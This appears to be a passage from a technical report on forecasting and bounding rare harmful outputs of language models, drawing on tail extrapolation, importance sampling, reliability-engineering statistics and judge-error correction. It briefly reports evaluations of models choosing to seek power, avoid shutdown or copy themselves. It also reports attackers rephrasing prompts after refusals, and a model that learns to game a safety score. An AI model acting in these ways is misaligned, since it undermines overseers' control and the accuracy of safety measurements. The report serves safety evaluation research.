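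For behaviour frequency, Jones and colleagues drew 1,000 random tests per topic and made a forecast only if the test contained no queries above the threshold. They tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. The baseline did so badly here because a slightly low estimate of the highest scores leads to an extremely low estimate of how many queries pass a high threshold. Averaging the line's forecasts over the random tests cut its typical error from a factor of 6 to 2.4, so much of the error comes from which queries happen to be in the test, and a developer with only one test can't reduce it by averaging.

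The aggregate-risk forecasts covered up to 500,000 queries. Jones and colleagues had only 100,000 different queries per topic, so they reused some, which slightly lowers the true risk in the largest deployments.

The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues compare these figures with 50%, the rate they would expect from an unbiased method. But the worst of n queries exceeds the 1-in-n level 63% of the time, so even a perfect estimate of that level would be too low that often. By that standard, the line's forecasts are considerably too high.

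Rough forecasts can still help with choices. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between spending a fixed budget on many queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku or fewer from the more expensive Sonnet, with the goal of finding a more dangerous query. The forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

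These tests use a fixed sentence as a stand-in for harmful output, but that sentence is only one of many possible harmful answers. The results are evidence about the shape of the tail of the sentence's probabilities, and they are evidence about actual harm only if the tail of harm probabilities has a similar shape.

### Sampling real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sent 10,000 queries per setting to Claude 3.5 Haiku and sampled 100 answers to each, or 500 where fewer than ten queries had produced a hit. An answer counted as a hit if it contained the topic's keyword anywhere. They left out topics where an initial 100 queries included one with a probability of 0.5 or more of producing a hit, because a developer would notice those without a forecast.

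Forecasts from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries were typically off by a factor of 1.5 for the worst of 1,000 to 10,000 queries. The average error in the probability itself was 0.17 according to the paper's main text and 0.12 according to its appendix. Assuming that the deployment's worst query would be no worse than the test's gave an average error of 0.29. When the worst query's probability was below 0.5 in the test but above it in deployment, the forecasts predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

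These errors are much smaller than those in the stand-in tests, partly because the probabilities are much higher. With 100 answers per query, the lowest nonzero probability a tester can record is 0.01. A query with no hits has a score of minus infinity and can't be one of the ten points, which is why some settings needed 500 answers. So many queries had no hits that Jones and colleagues couldn't fit the log-normal baseline.

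Picking the highest measured probabilities also favours queries that scored high by chance. If 1,000 queries all had a true probability of 0.01, at least one would almost certainly get five or more hits in 100 answers and appear to have a probability of 0.05 or more. The measured worst query in the deployment has the same upward bias, so comparing the forecast with it wouldn't reveal the problem. The judge is also crude, since it would count a refusal that mentions the keyword as a hit.

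The number of answers required is the main obstacle to wider use. A test of 1,000 queries with 100 answers each takes 100,000. Jones and colleagues suggest ending sampling early for queries unlikely to be among the ten worst, or estimating the probabilities by importance sampling.

### Misaligned actions and 100,000 system prompts

Another set of tests involved no attacker. Companies that build on a language model usually give it a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that set things like its role and tone. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, including sales, law and medicine. They then gave the model two-option questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Here p is the probability that the model picks that option under a given system prompt.

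The forecasts of the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 system prompts had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal baseline. They were too low 24% of the time. The advantage shrank when no system prompt in the test had pushed p above 0.5, with errors of 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast in these cases, because above 0.5 the bad option becomes the model's greedy answer. The two methods were about equally accurate when the researchers averaged p over sets of ten questions.

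Forecasting the share of system prompts that exceed 0.5 was harder. The line's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues also caution that a model's choices in artificial two-option questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

### How much ten scores can show

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts from ten scores are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test, and give no margins of error. In the worked example, doubling the probability at the 1-in-1,000 level from 0.0001 to 0.0002 would raise the forecast for a million queries from 0.065 to 0.14, and halving the probability to 0.00005 would lower the forecast to 0.026.

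Schwarzer and Niekum calculated how large the error is when the tail is perfectly straight. In the worked example, their result means that if the forecast is 0.004 for a deployment about 20 times the size of the test, the true value for the worst query could easily be 0.00007 or 0.05. Part of this error is unavoidable because the worst query in a deployment depends on chance. They show that no other way of extending the same ten scores could cut the average squared error by more than about half.

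They also found that the forecasts are too high on average when the tail is straight, because of where the method places the top scores and how it fits the line. For a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast would be correct for a deployment 460 times the size of the test. The bias grows with the length of the forecast, as Jones and colleagues found with their overestimates. Placing the scores differently would remove the bias.

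Curvature is a bigger danger, and ten scores are too few to rule it out. Statisticians describe it with a number called the tail index. The index is zero for a straight tail, positive if the highest scores rise faster than the line, and negative if they level off. Zhou (2026) calculates in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* that detecting a difference of 0.10 between two models' tail indexes takes about 1,570 scores above the cutoff for each model. By the same formula, an estimate from ten scores would have a standard error of about 0.3.

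An index of that size would greatly change the forecast. The table uses the same probabilities at the 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 levels as the worked example and changes only the tail index.

| Tail index | Forecast worst-query risk for a million queries |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.0016 |
| 0 (straight line) | 0.065 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 |

Zhou's own measurements show that a small sample can mislead. He gave four open models 30,000 prompts each and scored the toxicity of their answers. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to change its tail index by 0.28, and the fits passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the change was 0.009.

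The full data offer limited support for a straight tail. After converting the toxicity scores to an unbounded scale, Zhou estimated tail indexes between −0.18 and 0 and concluded that the tails are Gumbel-type. But for two of the four models, the 95% interval lies entirely below zero, so a straight line would probably be too high. The evidence for Jones and colleagues' line is also indirect, because Zhou's data are toxicity scores for single answers rather than each query's probability of producing harm.

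### When deployment brings new kinds of query

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to 3 billion means extrapolating by a factor of 3 million. They expect the line to extend that far, but a rare kind of query could make the forecast wrong. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses a trick that produces harmful output half the time. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss it, and the line fitted to the other queries would forecast a worst-query risk of 0.065 for a million queries, when the true value is at least 0.5.

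Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts could be dangerously low on real user prompts. They used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the median forecast, with no clear trend by model size.

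That is the most direct evidence against relying on the line, but the test conditions were unfavorable to the forecasts. Each forecast came from only 44 prompts, fewer than half as many as in Jones and colleagues' smallest tests, and the factors are for the deployment size at which each model's forecast did worst. The test also measured a narrow kind of harm, an offensive first word.

The errors can reverse direction with larger tests. Schwarzer and Niekum tried a similar offensive-word score on one small model, with deployments ten times the size of the test. Forecasts of this score were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. Forecasts of the toxicity and length of answers were too high at all three sizes, perhaps because those scores have an upper limit. A developer therefore can't correct the line by always adding the same margin.

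Anthropic's researchers propose training the model until the line fits. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. Their first attempts on the WildChat prompts ruined the models, which answered ordinary questions with strings of asterisks. A gentler version left the answers normal and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The researchers warn that a model trained on the score could learn to score well without becoming safer.

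In all their experiments, Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Real users may change what they ask after release, and attackers revise their prompts after refusals, as in the PAIR attack. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test queries only from the mildest type of prompt and the deployment queries from the other types. The typical error rose from less than two orders of magnitude to nearly four. They also proved that two sources of queries can be almost identical overall and still differ by any amount in their worst queries.

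*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, the paper by Pernice and Aranguri that introduced logit path extrapolation, suggests that the pattern Jones and colleagues found may reflect the variety of prompts in the dataset more than the model's answers. If so, a slope measured on queries written by Claude wouldn't apply to queries written by people, even for the same model.

### Estimated harm probabilities in place of stand-ins

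Angell and colleagues addressed the problem of stand-ins by using importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They first examined how much this probability depends on wording. They had the chatbot Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests, which were not meant to get around the models' refusals. Grok-3 declined to paraphrase the other four requests.

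The harm probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For each model, the table compares one request, about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, with the paraphrase that had the highest estimate.

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.0000009 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0000001 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

Taking the highest of 25 estimates tends to pick an overestimate, and the tiny figures for the original wording could be too low if the less safe copy missed some types of harmful answer. But Angell and colleagues confirmed that the wording matters by directly sampling 100 answers to each of 100 requests in both wordings. With Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst paraphrases got at least one harmful answer. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

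A forecast therefore needs a sample of the wordings that people use as well as the subjects they ask about.

Angell and colleagues then tested whether some of these queries could predict the worst-case risk on the rest. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to an evaluation set and 70% to a deployment set. Let F be the share of evaluation queries with a harm probability at or below some threshold. The chance that at least one of n new queries is above the threshold is then

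1 − Fⁿ

If 1% of the evaluation queries are above the threshold, F is 0.99 and the chance that at least one of 100 new queries is above it is 63%. The predictions closely matched the results on the deployment set at several thresholds.

This calculation doesn't use the straight-line fit from Jones and colleagues, so it doesn't test that fit. It also can't forecast anything worse than the evaluation set contains. If no evaluation query is above the threshold, F is 1 and the predicted risk is zero for any number of queries. The deployment set was only a little more than twice the size of the evaluation set, so the prediction required very little extrapolation.

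Angell and colleagues' description suggests that they assigned each paraphrase separately to the evaluation set or the deployment set. If so, nearly every request in the deployment set also had a paraphrase in the evaluation set, because the chance that all 25 paraphrases of a request landed in the deployment set is about 1 in 7,500. Keeping all the paraphrases of a request in the same set would show whether the prediction also works for new requests.

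## What a run of tests without failures can prove

Anthropic's forecasts need at least ten queries with a measurable harm probability. When a test produces no harmful answers, the developer knows little more than how many answers it produced. Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants have had this problem for decades, because their systems must fail so rarely that a test will probably never show a failure.

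The best-known reliability target in aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They concluded that testing alone can't show that complex software meets the target, as did Butler and Finelli (1993) in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

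### Waiting for one failure

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system with a 1-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours. The table gives the average wait for the first failure if testers run several copies at once.

| Copies on test | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
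| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is too few to judge a system reliably. Suppose the testers want at most a 5% chance of rejecting a good system and about a 1% chance of accepting one that fails ten times as often. They would have to wait for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies of the system.

Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem, because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. For one program, Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an earlier experiment and estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

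### An even chance of doing as well again

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how confident we should be about the future after a run without failures. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts with a belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and updates it with the test results.

The simplest prior is uniform, meaning that every failure rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p gives

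∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

In the same way, the chance of 2n clean tests in a row is 1/(2n + 1). Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that n more tests will be clean, given that n already have been:

(n + 1)/(2n + 1)

If we start with a uniform prior on the failure rate, then after 1,000 clean tests the chance that the next 1,000 are also clean is 1,001/2,001, or just over one half. Littlewood and Strigini give a continuous-time version, in which a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing. We would therefore have to observe a billion hours without failure before the chance of another billion reached one half.

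A uniform prior is arguably unreasonable for a well-made product, because it gives only a one-in-a-million chance, before any testing, that the failure rate is below 1 in a million. Littlewood and Strigini admit that their own version is unrealistic, but a modest change of prior doesn't help much. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, gives more weight to very low and very high rates. After n clean tests, it raises the chance that the next n will also be clean from 50% to about 71%.

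Only a strong prior makes a big difference to what you can conclude from a run without failures. In one example, a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an engineer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million more. Before the test, one prior that supports this conclusion already gave the system a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, so the run added only about four percentage points.

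### 275 million miles

Self-driving cars are a more familiar example. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculates that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

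Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take much longer, at 8.8 billion miles or 400 years with the same fleet. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing any improvement. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

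According to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, Waymo's self-driving taxis had driven 271 million miles by September 2026. That is nearly the distance in RAND's first calculation, but RAND's condition also requires that none of the miles involve a death. Human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance, too few for a precise comparison with any fleet. Crashes are frequent enough to show a clear difference over fewer miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or about 64 crashes instead of 203.

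### Three clean tests for every query

The same calculation applies to a language model. Suppose a developer expects N queries and wants to show, with 95% confidence, that they will lead to fewer than one harmful answer on average. The developer must then show that the harm rate is below 1/N, which by the rule of three takes about 3N tests without a failure.

Even this is weaker than showing that no harmful answer will occur, because when the expected number of harmful answers is one, the chance of getting at least one is still 63%. The table compares several claims about the next N answers, using the uniform prior for those about the chance of no harmful answers.

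| Claim about the next N answers | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% chance of no harmful answers | N |
| 95% confidence that the expected number is below 1 | 3N |
| 95% chance of no harmful answers | 19N |
| 95% confidence that the chance of any harmful answer is below 5% | 58N |

For a chatbot that gives 3 billion answers a day, covering a single day takes 3N, or 9 billion, tests. Running them would take far less than a million years. Butler and Finelli noted that their argument doesn't apply to systems that receive inputs slowly but can process test inputs quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, their target requires 1.14 million years of testing for a system with ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for a system with one input a day. A language model has a similar advantage, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and doesn't have to wait for users. At 500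 tokens per answer and an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, 9 billion answers would cost $4.5 million.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that faster computers have made very long tests practical for some systems. For those systems, the main doubts are whether the test conditions are realistic and whether the judge's verdicts are correct. They also reject the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

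### When clean tests count for less

The 3N rule requires independent tests that match real use. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study what happens when one failure makes the next more likely. Their model adds a second unknown, the chance that a test fails given that the previous one failed. If this chance is 90%, failures come in runs of ten on average. The same number of failures then forms only a tenth as many separate runs for a test to hit, so the developer needs about 30N clean tests instead of 3N.

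Failures could easily cluster like this in a chatbot. A user who gets a harmful answer may ask a follow-up question, and the model is likely to continue in the same way. Test prompts can also be related. If a developer writes 1,000 variations on each of 100 requests, the 100,000 prompts cover only 100 subjects, and a clean result is weak evidence about how the model handles a dangerous subject that isn't among them.

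A new version of the model is a different system, so strictly speaking the count of clean tests goes back to zero, even if the developer retrained the model to fix a failure that the test found. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. Passing the same prompts after retraining is especially weak evidence if the developer trained on them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for carrying evidence from one version to the next, but they depend on assumptions about whether the change is an improvement.

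Even if the model stays the same, its users may start asking different questions. The tests without failures would then no longer represent the queries the model receives.

### What engineers add to testing

Before a test, engineers usually know how similar products performed and what precautions went into the design, but they can rarely turn this knowledge into an exact probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them state only part of a prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that, of all the full priors consistent with that part, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

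Suppose a developer wants to show that the harm rate is below 1 in a million. Before testing, the developer is confident to some degree θ that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million. The most pessimistic prior puts all of θ at exactly 1 in 10 million and the rest just above 1 in a million, where clean tests have the most trouble ruling it out. After n clean tests, the confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million is about

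θ / [θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−0.0000009n)]

The number 0.0000009 is the difference between the two rates.

| Confidence before testing (θ) | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |

The rule of three gives 3 million. Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but only if that evidence is strong. With no prior confidence, the method never reaches 95%. In an online discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who helped reanalyse RAND's problem this way says that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

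For a language model, some of that confidence could come from earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, with no prior knowledge of a method's success rate, if n products made by that method have all met a target, the next one has a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of meeting it. Five successes would give 6/7, or 86%, and reduce the test in the example to about 1.3 million answers. But someone has to establish that the earlier models met the target, and a new model may differ from them in ways that affect whether it does too. Littlewood and Strigini found no good measure of how similar two products are, even for ordinary software.

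Engineers sometimes argue that a simple program has no faults, so its failure rate is exactly zero. This argument doesn't work for a chatbot that samples from all possible tokens, because nearly every harmful answer has at least a tiny probability.

Another approach is to release a product in stages, moving to a larger stage after each one without failures. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, a developer who wants a 95% chance of no failures in the next stage can make that stage only about 5% as long as all previous stages combined. Staged release limits the harm from an early failure, but it exposes real users to the risk in order to gather evidence.

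Engineers also add separate safety systems so that no single program has to be nearly perfect. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time of the 1993 paper, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The chatbot equivalent of a separate safety system is a filter that checks each answer. If the model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the filter misses 1 harmful answer in 100, multiplying the two rates gives 1 in a million, but this is correct only if the filter's miss rate holds for the harmful answers this model gives.

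That calculation assumes the two systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program. When run on a million inputs, several versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A harmful answer disguised as fiction might get past both a model's training and its filter. If the filter misses half of the harmful answers the model gives, the combined rate is 1 in 20,000.

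### Adding up harmful branches

A run of tests without failures puts an upper limit on the probability of harmful output. Nazeri and colleagues developed a method for finding a lower limit above zero for a single query, even when ordinary sampling produces no harmful answers.

The method treats all possible answers as a tree. The root is an empty answer, and each branch adds one token. Under its definition of harm, later text can't undo a harmful passage, so the search can stop as soon as an answer becomes harmful and count every continuation as harmful too. The combined probability of those continuations is the product of the token probabilities up to that point.

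Suppose the search finds two separate harmful branches, with probabilities of 0.00003 and 0.00001. No complete answer belongs to both, so the harm probability is at least 0.00004. The unexplored parts of the tree can add to this total but can't reduce it.

The total is a valid lower bound however the search chooses its branches. Nazeri and colleagues score each branch by combining its probability with how closely the model's internal activity resembles its activity on harmful answers. If the score is misleading, the search wastes time and finds a smaller total. In importance sampling, by contrast, a poor proposal can produce an estimate that is far too high.

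They tested the method on seven combinations of model and request, generating about 1,000 tokens each time. The table gives their results at temperature 1 when the model sampled only from the ten most likely tokens at each step.

| Model and request | 95% interval from plain sampling | Lower bound from the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosive for peaceful use | 0 to 26% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosive for a bomb | 0 to 5.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
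| Llama 3.2 3B, Wi-Fi hacking | 0 to 9.2% | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, bank robbery | 0 to 10.2% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explosive for a bomb | 0 to 6.4% | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, bank robbery | 2.4% to 20.7% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wi-Fi hacking | 0.6% to 16.1% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first five rows, the tree gives a positive lower bound where plain sampling gives zero. But most of these bounds are too low to matter in practice. At the rate in the first row, a billion such requests a day for a century would produce less than one harmful answer on average. In the last two rows, plain sampling found harmful answers, and its lower limits are about 6 million and 11 trillion times as high as the tree's. Those limits are much more useful, although they hold with 95% confidence rather than certainty.

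Plain sampling also produced few complete answers, because a thousand tokens is enough for only about a dozen in the first row and about 70 in the second. The tree search is most useful when a few short openings lead to harm. In one experiment, it found a low-probability token that was still among the model's ten most likely choices and led to harmful answers when the model picked it.

The certainty also depends on several conditions. Most of the experiments judged answers with a list of keywords, so a harmless answer containing one of the words would count as harmful. Restricting the model to ten tokens raises the probability of each one, so the bound doesn't automatically apply to a chatbot that samples from all tokens. Each branch must also be counted only once, but the paper's printed instructions for the second half of the search leave out the step of removing a branch after counting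 it, so a programmer who followed them literally could count it twice.

A high lower bound can prove that a model is unsafe. If a developer accepts at most a 1 in a million chance of harm per query and the tree gives a lower bound of 1 in 1,000, the model has failed. A low bound doesn't show that the model is safe, because the search may have missed almost all of the harm, as it did in the last two rows.

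In principle, the developer could also use the tree to get a guaranteed upper bound, by adding up the probabilities of complete harmless answers and subtracting the total from 1. But each long answer is so improbable that this would hardly ever work. If every answer had a probability below one in a billion, a billion harmless answers would still leave some of the probability unexplored.

### Does a model have a failure rate of its own?

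All these results depend on which queries the model receives. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a failure rate therefore belongs to a model together with a pattern of use. Engineers call this pattern an operational profile. It lists the possible queries and how often each one occurs. If P(x) is the share of queries that are x, and p(x) is the probability of a harmful answer to x, the deployment rate is

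Σ P(x) × p(x)

Two groups of users can send the same model different queries and get different failure rates. Zhao cites GPT-4o's scores on two reading tests, 90.9% and 55.2%. If nine tenths of a user's questions resemble the easier test and the rest resemble the harder one, about 13% of the answers will be wrong. If the proportions are reversed, about 41% will be wrong.

Users can also phrase the same request differently, and in Angell and colleagues' tests, rephrasing often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Zhao therefore wants a profile to include how people word their requests as well as what they ask for. Users may also disagree about what counts as a failure.

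The argument matters most when someone compares models. In this invented example, the safer model depends on who uses it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm probability for chemistry questions | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harm probability for other questions | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harmful answers per million if 1% of questions are about chemistry | 2 | 10 |
| Harmful answers per million if 50% are about chemistry | About 50 | 10 |

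Some facts about a model don't depend on its users. The harm probability for an exact query, with fixed settings and no earlier conversation, is the same whoever sends it. If one model had a lower harm probability than another for every query, it would be safer for everybody. And if no query had a harm probability above 1 in a million, the expected rate of harmful output wouldn't exceed 1 in a million for any group of users. But no test can check every query.

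A rate measured for one group of users can also put an upper limit on the rate for another. If no query is more than five times as common in the new group, each query's contribution to the rate grows by at most a factor of five, and so does the overall rate. A developer who has shown that the rate is below 1 in a million for current users can claim that it is below 5 in a million for the new ones. This argument fails if the new users send queries that the old ones never sent, because there is no limit to how much more common those queries have become.

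To estimate how many harmful answers its chatbot will give in total, a company can use the combined queries of all its users as the profile, without a separate rate for each user. A hospital deciding whether to use the same chatbot needs a rate for its own staff and patients, which could be much higher or lower than the overall rate.

Zhao presents this as a research programme and hasn't tested the full method. He also excludes attackers who adapt to a model's defences, because their queries depend on what works against that model. A developer therefore can't measure their pattern of use once and reuse it to test the next version.

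## How errors by the judge distort low rates

All the estimates above count the answers that a judge labels harmful. If the judge makes mistakes, that count differs from the number of answers that really are harmful, and the relative error grows as harm becomes rarer.

A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless answers it leaves unflagged, and its false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. Suppose 1 answer in 100,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000. In a million answers, ten are harmful, but the judge also flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so the measured rate is about 100 times too high. Sampling more answers reduces the random error in the measured rate but does not correct this bias.

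The table shows what happens at other rates if the judge also misses 10% of harmful answers.

| True rate | Measured rate | Measured rate divided by true rate | Share of flagged answers that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9.1% | 0.9 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0% | 1.0 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.19% | 1.9 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11% | 11 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.10% | 101 | 0.9% |

Missed harms lower the measured rate, and false positives raise it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the two errors cancel at one true rate, which is about 1% for this judge. Below that, the measured rate is too high. Missing 10% of harmful answers can lower the measured rate by at most 10%, but false positives can multiply it by any factor.

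### One false alarm in 10,000 answers

False positives distort an attack success rate at N even more, because a single one is enough to count a request as broken. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, a request with 10,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of at least one flag. A model that never produced anything harmful would then have a measured attack success rate of about 63%. Beyer and colleagues want researchers to account for the judge's false-positive rate whenever an attack gets many attempts, and to check the flagged answers by hand.

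The results of Angell and colleagues are the most vulnerable to false positives, because they counted a request if the judge flagged any of its 10,000 sampled answers. If the false-positive rate were the same for every request, a rate of 1 in 51,000 answers could produce the entire 17.9% they report for Olmo-3-7B, and a rate of 1 in 7,400 could produce the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The low figure for Olmo is also evidence that the judge rarely flags answers wrongly. If it had wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 of Olmo's answers to each request, Olmo's figure would have been at least 63%. But the judge may make more mistakes with another model's answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges are fallible, and they describe no human review of the flagged answers in their main text. Reading one flagged answer for each of Llama's 232 counted requests would be a quick first check.

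Importance sampling can magnify a false positive. In the earlier example with a harm probability of 0.0001 and 500 draws, each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0005. A refusal has a weight of about 1.25, because the target refuses more often than the less safe copy. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal, the estimate rises from 0.0001 to 0.0026. A tester should therefore read any flagged answer with an unusually large weight to check whether the judge made a mistake or the answer is a real type of failure that the copy rarely produces.

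Hughes and colleagues had the same problem with their 10,000 variations of each request, but they took more precautions. Their program discarded flagged answers that were 50 words or shorter, mostly repeated the request, or seemed to be decoding the scrambled text. It stopped at the first flagged answer it didn't discard, so they had at most 159 answers per model to read by hand in each run. They leave open whether a program could handle the false positives without human help.

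### The standard correction

If we know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, we can work back from the measured rate to the true one. The judge flags harmful answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity and harmless ones at a rate of 1 − specificity, so

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

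*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. They developed it for medical tests, which also produce false positives and miss some cases. The formula assumes that the judge does better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes when applying it to failure rates.

In the last row of the table, the measured rate is 0.001009. Subtracting the false-positive rate of 0.001 leaves 0.000009, and dividing by 0.899 gives the true rate of 0.00001. But this works only because we know the false-positive rate exactly. Suppose testers instead estimated it by running the judge on 10,000 answers that people had labeled harmless, and the judge flagged ten. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate then runs from about 0.00048 to 0.0018. The corrected rate is about 0.0006 at the lower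 end of that interval, or 60 times the true rate, and negative at the upper end.

When correcting for the judge's errors gives a negative rate, researchers usually replace it with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used a judge that had correctly rejected 91 of 94 human-labelled negative examples. That implies a false-positive rate of 3.2%, so the study set the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate was below 3.2%. With only 94 examples, however, the false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%, so a corrected rate of zero is not evidence that the true rate is tiny.

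### How many human labels it takes

Lee and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance of the corrected rate. If m is the measured rate, θ the corrected rate, s₁ the sensitivity and s₀ the specificity, the variance is

[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − θ)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/n₀ + θ² × s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers in the test, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people labelled to measure the judge's accuracy. Judging more answers shrinks only the first term. When harm is rare, the third term is close to zero, so in a large test most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity.

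If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, correcting for the errors of the judge in the table would take about 1.2 billion human-labelled harmless answers to get the relative error down to 10%. If people labelled the test answers without a judge, they would need only about 10 million. Correcting the judge this way saves labels only if its false-positive rate is lower than the rate of harm.

Lee and colleagues also propose starting with a small pilot and then collecting more labels of whichever type reduces the uncertainty most. By their variance formula, the best split in this example is about 10,000 harmless answers for every harmful one. That split helps, but the example still requires over a billion labels.

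Another method, prediction-powered inference, has people label a random sample of the test answers and uses the judge to refine the result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a version that works as follows:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the whole test − judge's rate in the sample)

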